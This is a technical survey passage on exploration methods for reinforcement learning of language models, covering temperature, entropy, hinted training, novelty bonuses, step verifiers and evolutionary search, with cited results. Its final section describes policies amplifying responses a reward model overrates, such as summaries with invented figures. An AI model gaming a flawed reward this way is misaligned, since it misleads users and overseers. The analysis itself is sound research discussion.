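In *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026) measured how the success rate of four open models changed with temperature on programming, mathematics and social-reasoning questions. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. Almost every question gave one of two curves. If the model's most likely answer at each step led to a correct solution, the success rate was 100% at T = 0 and fell as the temperature rose. Otherwise it was zero at T = 0, rose to a single peak and fell again, as in the two-option example. Harder questions had a narrower range of temperatures at which the success rate was at least half its peak, but the range shrank only with the logarithm of difficulty.

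Since the peak differs between questions, a developer might do better by spreading samples over several temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, tried this with four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks. They drew 1,024 samples at each temperature from 0.1 to 1.2 and one at zero. Together, these samples solved 7.3 percentage points more of the problems than 1,024 samples at 0.6 alone.

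That comparison gives the mixed temperatures twelve times as many samples. As a control, they drew 13,312 samples at a single temperature on AIME 2025 and found no further problems that the model solved with valid reasoning, whereas mixing temperatures added 6.7 points, which is only two problems out of 30. They also describe a problem that Qwen3-4B solved twice in 1,024 attempts at T = 0.7 and never at T = 0.9. Some of this apparent specialization is probably noise, because if the success rate were the same at both temperatures, both successes would still occur at T = 0.7 about a quarter of the time.

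Orly and colleagues' results suggest that mixing temperatures has a smaller advantage. They calculated the best allocation of samples to temperatures and found that it beat each fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some numbers of samples. Choosing a single temperature to suit the number of samples recovered much of that gain. Mixing is therefore most useful when a developer can't tune the temperature first.

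### Entropy loss during training

At one token position, the *entropy* of the model's choices is

H = −Σ_i p_i log p_i

which is zero when one token is certain and grows as the probability spreads out. For two options it is 0.69 at even odds and 0.056 at 99 to 1. Reinforcement learning usually lowers it, which leaves later training steps with less variety to learn from.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with up to 32 billion parameters without any measure to preserve entropy. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the improvement in performance. By step 800, both figures were above 90%. The relation between validation accuracy R and entropy fitted a simple curve:

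R = −a · exp(H) + b

On this curve, accuracy reaches its maximum, b − a, when entropy is zero. A curve fitted to the first 36 steps for the Qwen2.5 models predicted their accuracy over the next 200 steps with a typical error of about one percentage point.

This is useful for forecasting a run, but it doesn't prove that entropy loss causes the plateau, because a curve with two adjustable numbers will often fit two quantities that change quickly and then level off. Cui and colleagues note that other starting models, and training on responses from other sources, have produced different entropy patterns. They attribute the ceiling to the way entropy falls in language models rather than to an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

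They also derive why entropy falls. For a softmax policy with separate scores, one update changes the entropy at a given position by approximately

−η · Cov(log π(a), π(a) · A(a))

where a runs over the possible choices, A(a) is the advantage and Cov is the covariance. Reinforcing an option that is already common lowers entropy, and reinforcing a rare one raises it. With two options at 90% and 10%, moving the common one to 95% cuts entropy from 0.33 to 0.20, while moving the rare one to 20% raises it to 0.50. Most successes come from common choices, so the usual update narrows the distribution.

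Clipping, which limits probability changes during training, adds to the narrowing. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves that, with random rewards, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Many recipes therefore relax the upper limit, which is called clip-higher. *Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (2026) reports that clip-higher keeps more of the updates that raise entropy.

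Cui and colleagues instead restrained the tokens that contribute most to the covariance. Their KL-Cov method applies a KL penalty to those tokens. The *Recipe* documentation for verl, an open-source training library, lists the results. For Qwen2.5-32B, average accuracy was 45.8% with GRPO, 47.2% with clip-higher and 52.2% with KL-Cov. The gain was only about two points for the 7-billion-parameter model.

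Later experiments show that preserving more entropy isn't always better. *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) compared several methods on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters, and the amount of entropy they preserved did not predict their ranking on accuracy or pass@64. One method reduced entropy almost to zero early in training, yet its 7B model reached 71.0% on MATH500. With Clip-Cov, the other method from Cui and colleagues, the 7B model's accuracy fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000, as responses reached the length limit without giving a final answer.

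Adding a reward for entropy can fail too. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) added one while training Qwen3-4B-Instruct on problems it almost never solved. Entropy rose out of control, and the model solved about the same share of problems within eight attempts as it did with ordinary training. Raising the upper clipping limit also increased entropy, but the model did not solve noticeably more problems.

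Raising the sampling temperature after training can't simply undo the narrowing. Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, but this did not restore its pass@k. Two models can have the same entropy but spread it over different choices. If training has made the right token less likely than a wrong one, it will still be less likely at a higher temperature.

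### Randomness at the decisive tokens

A more selective approach is to find the positions where a choice matters. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) recorded the entropy at more than a million token positions while Qwen3-8B solved AIME problems. It was below 0.01 at about half the positions and above 0.672 at only a fifth, which they call *forking tokens*. The high-entropy tokens were often words that set the direction of an argument, such as "however", "suppose" and "since", while the low-entropy ones tended to complete words, code or formulas.

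In one experiment, forking tokens were sampled at one temperature and all other tokens at another. Lowering the temperature did more harm at the forks than elsewhere. Raising it worked much better at the forks than elsewhere, where it could produce nonsense. This matches the worked example, in which a high temperature at routine tokens makes errors accumulate.

They then trained models using only the updates from the top fifth of tokens. For Qwen3-8B, accuracy was about the same as when training on all tokens. For the 32-billion-parameter model, it was 7.7 points higher on AIME 2024 and 11.0 higher on AIME 2025. Training on the other 80% of tokens clearly made performance worse.

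But entropy shows only where the model is undecided, and the model can also be confidently wrong at a position that decides the answer. In the worked example, the position that needs the unlikely token has an entropy of 0.056, so this method would not raise the temperature there. Training may not correct this. In a run with Qwen3-14B, about 87% of the top fifth of positions by entropy were the same before and after training.

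Four papers from 2026 refine the idea without removing this difficulty. *PAEC* penalizes low entropy only at positions it identifies as sensitive decisions. *STARE* changes the weight of updates at tokens that strongly affect entropy, and reports thousands of stable training steps and gains of 4% to 8% over DAPO and other methods on AIME. *Beyond Surface Alignment* recommends exploring early in a response, where uncertainty is usually greater. *Look Inward to Explore Outward* trains the model to set its own temperature at each position, but the model learns this from the same task reward, so the method still depends on finding some successes.

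### More problems or more wordings

"Prompt diversity" can mean training on a wider range of problems, or it can mean rewording the same problem or changing its context. These two approaches can have very different effects on a response that the model almost never samples.

Training on a new problem, such as an easier one in a curriculum, helps with the original problem only if both need similar skills. When Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems alone, it solved them in 13.6% of single attempts. Adding 256 easier problems lowered this rate to 8.2%, and adding about 1,000 lowered it to 2.2%. Performance on AIME 2025 rose, so the model was learning, but mainly from problems like those it could already solve.

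Qu and colleagues call this *ray interference*, in which updates keep improving performance on problems that already earn rewards and slow progress on the rest. The extra problems may also have taken up a larger share of training. A smaller experiment helps separate the two explanations. Adding an unrelated easy problem to training on a single hard one greatly slowed learning of the hard problem, while adding a similarly easy but closely related problem slightly sped it up.

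Changing the wording or context instead changes the probability of the response itself. Each token's probability depends on the prompt as well as on the tokens before it, so π(y|x) and π(y|x, c), where c is added context, can differ by many orders of magnitude. As an extreme example, the movie quote that Clay and colleagues' models never produced would become almost certain if the prompt contained it and asked for a copy.

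Less direct context can have the same effect. Suppose a model tries the right substitution for an integral once in 10,000 attempts, and then solves the integral 30% of the time. Its success rate by this route is 0.003%. A prompt that suggests the substitution skips the unlikely step and may raise the rate to about 30%. Context can also lower a success rate, as announcing Python code did for one Llama model in Shao and colleagues' experiments.

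*P^2O* (2026) applies this to groups with no successes. It sampled six responses to each of 1,980 hard problems with the plain prompt, and six more with an automatically optimized template. The template produced some successes, and therefore some variation in reward, where the plain prompt had produced only failures. Some of this could be luck, since a second batch with the plain prompt would also have included a few successes.

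Varied wordings may also help keep training stable. *PrAg-PO* (2026) mixed several templates, some for explicit steps and others for reflection, in one run on a fixed set of problems. This delayed training collapse, and the model performed competitively on mathematics benchmarks with the ordinary template. Templates can change how a model approaches a problem, but they seldom give it an idea it lacks.

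### Training with partial solutions

A partial solution can supply that idea. Let z be the opening of a correct solution and w the rest. The chance of writing both is

π(z, w|x) = π(z|x) · π(w|x, z)

Putting the opening z in the prompt removes the first factor, the probability that the model writes z itself. If the model writes z once in a million attempts but finishes the solution from z in 20% of attempts, a group of eight responses with z in the prompt has an 83% chance of containing at least one success.

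Qu and colleagues built *privileged on-policy exploration* (POPE) on this idea. The developer proceeds as follows:

1. Collect problems on which the starting model fails in all of 128 long attempts.
2. Take a human-written solution to each and cut it at evenly spaced points.
3. Find the shortest opening from which the model succeeds at least once. If none works, use a random opening shorter than a quarter of the solution.
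4. Make a guided prompt from the problem, the opening and an instruction to continue from it.
5. Run GRPO on equal numbers of plain and guided prompts, scoring only the final answers.

The model learns from its own continuations of the human-written text, so it never has to imitate the text itself. An instruction-tuned model can follow an opening that it would almost never have written. The opening is short because one that solved most of the problem would leave the model little to learn. *Boosting LLM Exploration via Weak-Model Guidance in RLVR* (2026) takes openings from a small auxiliary model instead of human solutions.

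The table gives results in percent, all with the plain prompt. HMMT is a mathematics competition that is usually harder than AIME.

| Training | Hard set, pass@1 | Hard set, pass@16 | HMMT 2025, pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6 | 7.4 | 29.1 |
| Hard problems | 13.6 | 32.9 | 31.0 |
| Hard problems with POPE | 15.5 | 42.5 | 37.8 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems | 2.2 | 25.1 | 37.0 |
| Hard and 1,000 easy problems with POPE | 14.0 | 36.4 | 40.5 |

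Guidance raised pass@16 on the hard set by almost 10 points when the model trained only on hard problems. It also prevented most of the damage from adding easy problems. However, the hard set is also the training set, so HMMT is the better test of whether the model learned something general. The starting model could already solve the hard problems occasionally, with an average success rate of 0.6%, or about one in 175 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning found enough of these successes to make considerable progress.

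### How guided practice improves the plain prompt

Success with a hint would be of little use if the model still needed the hint afterwards. Qu and colleagues explain how the improvement carries over to the plain prompt by splitting a solution into reaching a promising intermediate point and finishing from there. Suppose the model, given the plain prompt, reaches such a point in 1% of attempts and finishes correctly in 1% of those. Its success rate is then 0.01%, and about one in 1,250 groups of eight attempts contains a success.

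If guided practice raises the success rate from the promising point to 60%, the success rate with the plain prompt becomes 0.6%, even if the model still reaches that point only 1% of the time. About one group in 21 then contains a success, so ordinary updates on the plain prompt can reinforce the steps that lead to that point. POPE therefore keeps both guided and plain prompts in the training mixture.

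This works only if guided and unguided responses overlap. Models trained to reason at length often go back over earlier steps, so in guided responses they restate or rework parts of the hint. The model then practises from positions closer to the original problem, including some it could reach without help.

Qu and colleagues tested the overlap explanation by telling the model to continue without repeating or referring to the partial solution. The model then solved more guided problems but had a lower pass@32 on the plain versions. This supports the explanation, although the test used only one model and the changed instruction may have affected its reasoning in other ways.

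### Learning from a changed sampler

Hot sampling and hints create a statistical problem. The software draws responses from a changed sampler μ, but the developer wants to improve the original policy π(y|x). The standard correction multiplies each response's contribution by an *importance weight*:

w(y) = π(y|x) / μ(y)

Averaging over many samples cancels the factor μ(y) and gives the same update as sampling from π. This works only if μ can produce every response that matters under π.

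In the worked example, raising the temperature only at the decisive position increases the chance of the unlikely token from 1% to 9.1%. Its importance weight there is 0.01/0.091, or about 0.11. Successes are about nine times as frequent and each counts about a ninth as much, so the average update is unchanged, but successes arrive sooner and more regularly. The chance of seeing the token at least once in 100 draws at that position rises from 63% to more than 99.9%.

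Uniform heating produces much noisier weights, because the weight of a response is the product of the ratios at all its tokens. Suppose a response has 100 tokens, each chosen from two options with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and is sampled at T = 2. A typical response picks the less likely option about nine times and has a weight of around 0.000005. A response that always picks the likelier option has a weight of about 5,300, but only one in 14,400 heated responses does so. The estimate therefore depends on a few very large weights, and by the usual measure of effective sample size, about 2,100 heated responses are equivalent to one ordinary response. GRPO usually applies the ratios token by token and clips them, which limits the noise but makes the correction inexact.

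Hints lead to tiny weights for a similar reason. If a correct response has a probability of 10% with the hint and one in a million without it, its weight is 0.00001. With exact weighting, the average update would be no larger than with ordinary sampling.

Data sampled with a different temperature or prompt can still teach the original policy. If the sampler differs only slightly, or only at a few tokens, the importance weights stay moderate. A developer can also leave out the weights and train the model to imitate the successful responses with the plain prompt. As in distillation, this training does not shrink the update for responses that the original policy rarely produces.

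Training a model to imitate text unlike its own can also damage it. After fine-tuning on complete human solutions, Qu and colleagues' model solved 2.0% of the hard set in one attempt, and its score on AIME 2025 fell from 48.1% to 33.9%. Fine-tuning on the human openings followed by the model's own successful continuations did less harm, but accuracy on the hard set still reached only 5.1%, compared with 13.6% after ordinary reinforcement learning.

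POPE avoids the weighting problem by keeping the hint in the prompt during the update. The response then comes from the same conditional policy that training updates, so the importance weights stay close to 1. Performance on the plain prompt improves only through the network's shared parameters, which is why the overlap matters. Qu and colleagues expect this not to be enough when the model lacks the knowledge a solution requires. In that case, a developer may have to train the model directly on the missing material.

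## Search and novelty bonuses

Temperature and prompts change which responses a model samples. A search method also chooses which of those responses to score, keep or extend, which can save reward queries, samples or both. Scoring only a varied selection of responses saves reward queries but not samples. Checking a solution after every step can save both, because the model doesn't waste samples continuing a bad start.

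### Labelling only what is new

*SpannerSampling*, Foster and colleagues' algorithm, begins by requesting rewards only for responses whose features differ in new ways. With linear softmax policies, the difference in reward between two responses is a weighted sum of the differences in their d features. The algorithm measures how new a feature difference v is by

novelty(v) = vᵀ S⁻¹ v, where S = λI + Σ_j v_j v_jᵀ

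Here the v_j are the differences it has already labelled, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive constant. Suppose λ = 1 and every difference has length 1 and lies along one of d perpendicular axes. The novelty of a difference is then 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of earlier labelled differences along the same axis.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take a prompt and draw many pairs of responses from the base model.
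2. Compute the novelty of each pair's feature difference. At the first pair above a threshold, request rewards for both responses and move on to the next prompt. Discard the other pairs without labelling them.
3. Fit weights that predict the observed differences in reward.
4. Truncate the prediction by setting it to zero for any difference whose novelty is still above the threshold.
5. Draw fresh responses from the base model, and accept each one with a probability proportional to exp(predicted reward/β), where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Request rewards for an accepted response and for an ordinary base response, then return to step 3.

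In the example with perpendicular axes, a threshold of 0.1 allows at most nine labelled pairs per axis in the first phase. With 100 features, the limit is 900 pairs, whether the model draws ten thousand responses or ten billion. More sampling therefore improves the search without raising this limit.

On the hidden-response problem behind Theorem 2.1, two null responses have a feature difference of zero, so the algorithm discards the pair. When the hidden response appears, its feature difference from the null response is new, so the algorithm requests two rewards. Online DPO would have labelled every draw up to that point.

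The truncation in step 4 limits the number of draws needed for resampling. The exponential in step 5 magnifies errors, so without truncation an overestimated reward in an unfamiliar direction could make the algorithm search for responses that the base model almost never produces. Truncation usually keeps a response at most about C_cov times as likely under the new distribution as under the base model, where C_cov is the coverage coefficient. Step 5 then needs roughly C_cov draws for each response it accepts.

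Ignoring constants and logarithms, Theorem 3.1 gives the totals

T_data ≈ R_max² · d² / (β · min{ε, β})

T_comp ≈ C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · T_data²

where T_data counts rewards, T_comp counts samples, R_max is the largest reward and ε is the allowed shortfall from the optimum. The coverage coefficient appears only in the sample count. These guarantees are far from practical, though. With 100 features, R_max = 1 and β = ε = 0.1, they allow a million labels and 10¹⁴ · C_cov samples. The final policy also needs about C_cov base samples for every response it produces, because it still works by drawing and rejecting. A developer could train the model to imitate the accepted responses, but the theorem doesn't cover that step.

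### Why exploring with the trained policy is harder

Many exploration methods, such as XPO, instead change the training objective and then label the resulting policy's samples with rewards. Foster and colleagues call an algorithm *proper* if every response it labels comes from some policy in the class it is training. SpannerSampling isn't proper, because it chooses which of the base model's responses to label, and a linear softmax policy generally can't reproduce its truncated distribution.

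Their Theorem 4.1 shows that this freedom matters. If the randomized exponential time hypothesis holds, a widely used conjecture that certain logic problems take exponential time to solve, then no proper algorithm can keep its label count polynomial in d, 1/β and 1/ε while also running in polynomial time, even if the running time may also grow polynomially with exp(1/β), the upper limit on the coverage coefficient.

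The proof encodes a logic problem in the features. Each response corresponds to a clause, a short list of conditions that must all hold, and the policy's weights correspond to an assignment of true or false to the variables. Every policy puts almost all its probability on a useless null response unless its weights satisfy many clauses at once. If an algorithm labelled ordinary samples, nearly every label would go to the null response. Finding weights that avoid the null response requires approximately solving the logic problem, which is computationally hard. SpannerSampling avoids having to solve it by drawing many responses from the base model and leaving the null ones unlabelled.

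The theorem is a worst-case result for linear softmax policies and a single prompt. A neural network might be able to represent more useful exploratory policies, and Foster and colleagues leave open whether a different kind of policy would make training-time exploration efficient.

### Selecting a varied subset

In a real model, the features can come from the network's own hidden states, the lists of numbers from which it computes its scores for the next token. *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called *RepExp*. For each response, RepExp averages the last layer's hidden states over all tokens, then compresses the average to 512 numbers with a random projection. It then applies the same novelty formula, known as an *elliptical bonus*, to these numbers.

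RepExp selects k responses from a pool of N by starting with a random one and repeatedly adding the response that is most novel relative to those already chosen. If a pool of 1,000 responses contains 10 correct ones, finding the first by checking in random order takes 91 checks on average. If the pool contains only 20 distinct approaches, one of them correct, checking one response from each approach finds a correct response in at most 20 checks.

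Tuyls and colleagues measured how many selected responses a checker had to examine before it found a correct one. On this measure, RepExp improved on random selection by more than 50% for Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of programming problems and the Game of 24, an arithmetic puzzle. The benefit was greatest on the hardest questions and depended on the quality of the model's representations. The strongest models almost always benefited, while some weak ones, such as the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, did no better or did worse. RepExp also failed to help when the pool came from high-temperature sampling, probably because incoherent text looks novel too.

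RepExp's largest saving was for protein sequences, where it reduced the average number of checks from 240.3 to 6.7. Real verification requires laboratory work, but the researchers counted a sequence as successful if a structure-prediction model gave it high confidence scores. Nobody knows whether laboratory tests would show a similar saving.

Selection can only return responses that are already in the candidate pool, so the success rate of any k selected responses is at most the pool's pass@N. If each candidate has a 0.00001 probability of being correct, a pool of 2,048 has only a 2% chance of containing a correct response. Tuyls and colleagues acknowledge that the method reduces verifier calls but not computation.

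Adding the bonus to the token scores during generation can produce responses that ordinary sampling would be unlikely to reach. On 200 hard MATH questions, this method solved fewer problems than ordinary sampling when few responses were generated, but more once the number of responses passed roughly 512 to 640. It also needs at least one extra pass through the network for every token.

### Novelty as an extra reward

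For training, Tuyls and colleagues add the bonus to the reward in GRPO:

r_i + b · h_iᵀ S⁻¹ h_i

Here r_i is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise, h_i is the response's representation, b sets the size of the bonus, and S now includes every response in the rollout group. This bonus lies between 0 and 1 before multiplication by b.

The bonus gives GRPO a training signal even when every response is wrong. Suppose seven of eight wrong responses have the same representation of length 1, the eighth is perpendicular to them, and λ = 1. The bonus is 1/8 for each of the seven and 1/2 for the eighth. Standard GRPO turns these into advantages of −0.38 and +2.65, the same values as for seven failures and one success. Dividing by the standard deviation cancels the bonus's weight b, so even a tiny bonus has this effect. The update makes the unusual response more likely whether it contains a promising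 idea or nonsense. In a group with both successes and failures, correctness has more influence on the advantages than the bonus does if b is small.

Tuyls and colleagues compared RepExp with ordinary GRPO and with the *unlikeliness reward*, which He and colleagues proposed in 2025. The unlikeliness reward multiplies the ordinary reward by a larger factor for responses the current policy was less likely to produce. This favours rare correct responses, which ordinary GRPO tends to make even rarer. But wrong responses still get zero reward, so a group with no correct responses produces no update.

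RepExp, GRPO and the unlikeliness reward were all applied to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. On AIME 2024, RepExp's pass@80 matched GRPO's pass@256, so it needed about a third as many samples. The unlikeliness reward had a slightly higher pass@k than RepExp on AIME for k below 64, but a lower one for larger k. On MATH and GSM8K, RepExp roughly matched or beat the unlikeliness reward from k = 2 upward. Across the three benchmarks, RepExp reached the unlikeliness reward's pass@256 with 2.1 to 4.1 times fewer samples.

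Much of RepExp's lead over GRPO at large k arises because GRPO did worse than the starting model, while RepExp matched or improved on it. The evidence that RepExp makes new problems solvable is weak, because AIME is a small benchmark and the training experiments used only one model.

RepExp's responses to MATH questions were also less likely under the starting model than GRPO's. Tuyls and colleagues take this as a sign that training went beyond sharpening. However, their measurement included wrong responses as well as correct ones, and a bonus for unusual text would be expected to lower the likelihood of responses anyway.

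The bonus is also limited to comparing a response with others from the same training step. Because RepExp keeps no record of earlier attempts, it can reward the same three wrong approaches at every step if the model keeps trying them.

### Checking each step

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each one right with probability 0.1. A complete attempt then succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰, so finding a solution takes about ten billion attempts. If a checker can confirm each step before the model continues, each step takes ten attempts on average, so the whole solution takes about 100 attempts at single steps.

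A step-level version of the coverage coefficient captures this difference. It is the largest ratio between the target policy's probability of a step and the base model's, given the same earlier steps. In the example it is 10, while the coefficient for whole responses is 10¹⁰. Foster and colleagues prove in Theorem 5.1 that the number of samples a multi-step version of SpannerSampling needs is polynomial in the step-level coefficient, the number of steps and the number of features.

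This algorithm receives rewards only for complete responses. It works backward from the last step and learns how promising each partial response is. The theorem therefore makes the strong assumption that the best policy is itself a linear softmax at every step. Under this assumption, how promising a partial response is can be predicted from its features. A final reward that is linear in the features doesn't guarantee this. Foster and colleagues describe the theorem as a proof of concept because its polynomials are much larger than SpannerSampling's.

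Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, define the ideal score for a partial response as the average final score of the base model's completions of it. They call this its *value*, V. Choosing each step with probability proportional to

π_ref(step | earlier steps) · V(earlier steps and this step)

produces exactly the target distribution over complete responses. The cost is roughly the number of steps times the step-level coefficient, or 10 · 10 = 100 in the example.

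Learning V can bring the coverage problem back. Developers often estimate it by sampling the model's completions of partial responses and recording the final rewards. After a correct first step in the example, nine steps remain, so V is 10⁻⁹ and a developer would need about a billion completions to see one success. A step checker avoids this problem only if it gets its information another way, such as from known correct steps or similar easier problems. A proof checker can confirm that a line follows from earlier ones, but many valid lines don't lead to a proof.

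### Imperfect checkers and backtracking

A checker that makes mistakes still helps, but much less. Suppose that, in the ten-step example, it accepts every correct step and also 10% of the wrong ones. An accepted step is then correct with probability 0.1/(0.1 + 0.09) = 53%, and all ten are correct in only 0.16% of full attempts. If a reliable final check rejects the wrong solutions, finding a correct one takes about 32,000 step attempts, compared with 100 when the step checker makes no mistakes. If the step checker accepts only 1% of wrong steps, the search takes about 220.

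Small scoring errors can also distort the results when every response is acceptable. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, responses are strings of the letters *a*, *b* and *c*, and any string without a *c* is correct. If the scorer overrates every partial string ending in *a* by 10%, a sampler that relies on these scores picks *a* 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The difference is hard to notice in a string of 100 letters. In 10,000 letters, the sampler writes about 5,238 *a*'s, while the target distribution averages 5,000 with a standard deviation of 50, so the two distributions barely overlap.

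In a second example, the scores lag one step behind, so they don't help the sampler choose the next step, and it does no better than the base model. But a late score can still show that the previous step was a mistake, which would be useful if the sampler could undo it.

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, *VGB*, can do this. Let V̂ be the imperfect estimate of V. At each move, VGB stays where it is with probability 1/2, for mathematical reasons. Otherwise, it adds a step or deletes the last one, choosing among the options in proportion to their weights. Adding a given step has weight π_ref(step | earlier steps) · V̂(new partial response), and deleting the last step has weight V̂(current partial response).

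Errors in intermediate scores cancel in the long run. The partial responses form a tree, where each link joins a partial response to a version one step longer. The two kinds of move give each link the same weight in both directions, π_ref(longer response) · V̂(longer response). Such a walk visits each point in proportion to the total weight of its links. A complete response has only one link, so if its final score is exact, VGB visits it in proportion to π_ref times that score, as intended.

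The walk also has to be reasonably fast. Theorem 4.1 of the paper assumes that every intermediate score is within a constant factor of the truth. For responses of H steps, the number of moves VGB needs then grows roughly as H², and it must repeat the walk about H times to end at a complete response. The computation per move depends on the step-level coefficient, not the coefficient for whole responses. A second theorem requires only that scores be accurate on average over the target policy's partial responses, but it needs more computation and gives a weaker guarantee.

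Rohatgi and colleagues prove that no efficient algorithm can rely solely on a scorer being accurate on average over the base model's responses. If the good partial responses are rare under the base model, the scorer can be wrong about all of them and still have a low average error.

Their small-scale experiments support the theory. When a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote test cases for a Python function, VGB matched the correct distribution of test-case lengths more closely than step-by-step sampling did, with an error of 69.8 versus 92.2. The share of distinct test cases was nearly the same for both methods. VGB usually requires more computation. The experiments provide little evidence about long mathematical solutions.

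*Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (Li, Qian and Mou, 2026) describes a simpler form of search that needs no step checker. The search generates several 100-token openings, completes each one several times, and scores the completions with a reward model. It then estimates how high the best of many further completions of each opening would score, and spends the remaining budget on the opening with the highest estimate. With 500 samples per problem, a Llama model reached a total score of 91.2 this way, compared with 61.5 when the search chose the opening with the highest average score.

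These scores come from the reward model, so they don't show that more answers were correct. The method also needs graded scores. If success is all or nothing and none of the initial completions succeeds, every opening gets the same low score.

### Building on earlier results

Search can also keep its best results and ask the model to improve them. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that does this with computer programs. The user supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores any program automatically. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

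1. Take a program from a database, along with others that serve as inspiration.
2. Put the programs and their scores in a prompt, and ask a language model for changes.
3. Apply the changes and run the evaluator on the new program.
4. Store promising programs in the database for later prompts.

The model's weights stay the same, but each improvement changes the context for the next samples. Suppose a good program is ten improvements away from the starting one, and the model finds each improvement once in 1,000 attempts. Finding them one at a time takes about 10,000 attempts. The probability of making all ten in one attempt would be 10⁻³⁰ if they were independent. Search can therefore reach a program that is far too rare to sample from the original prompt, provided that each improvement along the way is common enough to find and raises the score.

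AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers using 48 multiplications, which Novikov and colleagues describe as the first improvement in this setting in 56 years. They also report that, on a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. AlphaEvolve needs thousands of samples, while its predecessor, FunSearch, used millions, and it can use around 100 hours of computation to evaluate one program.

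People also do part of the searching. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that expert users worked for many months to find the constraints and scores that guided AlphaEvolve toward valid solutions. AlphaEvolve's results therefore depend on the model, the search and expert guidance. Other systems seem able to match some of them, since *CodeEvolve* (2025), an open-source alternative, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks.

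Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, also update the model during the search. Their method, *TTT-Discover*, runs reinforcement learning on a single problem. It needs only one excellent solution, so it replaces the average reward with

log(average of exp(βR))

where R is the reward and β now sets how strongly the objective favours the highest rewards. Suppose a safe approach always scores 1, while a risky one scores 1.5 in 1% of attempts and 0 otherwise. The average reward strongly favours the safe approach. With β = 10, the new objective is 10.0 for the safe approach and 10.4 for the risky one.

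TTT-Discover starts each group of attempts from an earlier solution s, which it chooses by the highest value of

Q(s) + c · P(s) · √(1 + T) / (1 + n(s))

Q(s) is the best reward of any solution generated directly from s, and P(s) is larger for solutions that rank higher in the database. T is the total number of expansions so far, n(s) is the number of times the search has expanded s or its descendants, and c sets the strength of exploration. The second term is a novelty bonus that shrinks as the search returns to the same solution.

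Each run used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, for 50 training steps with 512 attempts each, at a cost of about $500.

| Problem | Best human result | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|
| Erdős minimum overlap bound (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380876 |
| GPU program, A100 chip (lower is better) | 4,531 µs | 2,198 µs |
| GPU program, H100 chip (lower is better) | 1,371 µs | 1,161 µs |
| AtCoder programming contest (higher is better) | 566,997 | 567,062 |
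| Single-cell data denoising (higher is better) | 0.64 | 0.71 |

The gains vary greatly. The GPU program takes less than half as long on the A100, while the contest score rises by about 0.01%. On the Erdős problem, AlphaEvolve had already reached 0.380924. Yuksekgonul and colleagues also report significant improvements over ThetaEvolve, a similar method, with the same model and amount of compute. Their comparison with an open-source version of AlphaEvolve is less informative, because that system's long prompts left the model too little room to finish many of its responses.

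Updating a large model for every problem takes a lot of compute, so *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes. A larger model writes the solutions and stays fixed.

In all these problems, a slightly better solution scores higher than a slightly worse one. If every response short of a full solution scores zero, as in the hidden-response problem, the database never receives a better starting point, and the search has to find the full solution by chance.

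## Which reward-model errors fresh samples can correct

A search finds whatever its evaluator scores highly. If the evaluator is a reward model, that includes bad responses that the reward model overrates. Developers correct these errors by collecting new judgements and refitting the reward model, but people can judge only responses that a person or model has produced.

### One round of labelling

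In the simplest form of training with a reward model, developers collect judgements and fit the reward model only once. The policy then generates new responses throughout training, and the same reward model scores all of them. Nobody checks those scores, so the fresh responses don't correct the reward model's errors.

A round that can correct errors has four steps:

1. Draw responses from the current policy, usually in pairs.
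2. Have people or another AI system judge them.
3. Add the judgements to the earlier ones and refit the reward model.
4. Train the policy against the refitted reward model, then start again.

The literature uses "online" for both procedures. Foster and colleagues use it when the learner gets a new reward for each response it submits. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) uses it when the policy generates new responses during training but the reward model is trained on a fixed set of judgements.

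A fresh label helps only if the judge notices the mistake in the sample. If raters don't check the figures in summaries, they will keep preferring confident summaries with invented figures, and the refitted reward model will keep overrating them. The calculations below assume that judges are right.

### Overrated and underrated responses

Under the KL-regularized optimum, a reward-model error of e on one response multiplies that response's odds by exp(e/β), compared with the policy that correct scores would produce. With β = 0.1, overrating a response by 0.8 multiplies its odds by exp(8) ≈ 2,981, and underrating it by 0.8 divides them by the same factor.

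The table shows what this does when all responses are equally good and the reward model misjudges only one of them.

| Error | Base probability | Probability after training | Chance of appearing in 1,000 labelled samples | Expected number in a billion deployed responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrated by 0.8 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.30% | 95% | 3 million |
| Overrated by 0.8 | 10⁻⁹ | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 3,000 |
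| Underrated by 0.8 | 1% | 0.0003% | 0.3% | 3,400 |

Training on the wrong score makes the error visible, because the response in the first row then appears about three times in 1,000 samples. Judges give it low ratings, the refitted reward model lowers its score, and the next policy produces it less often.

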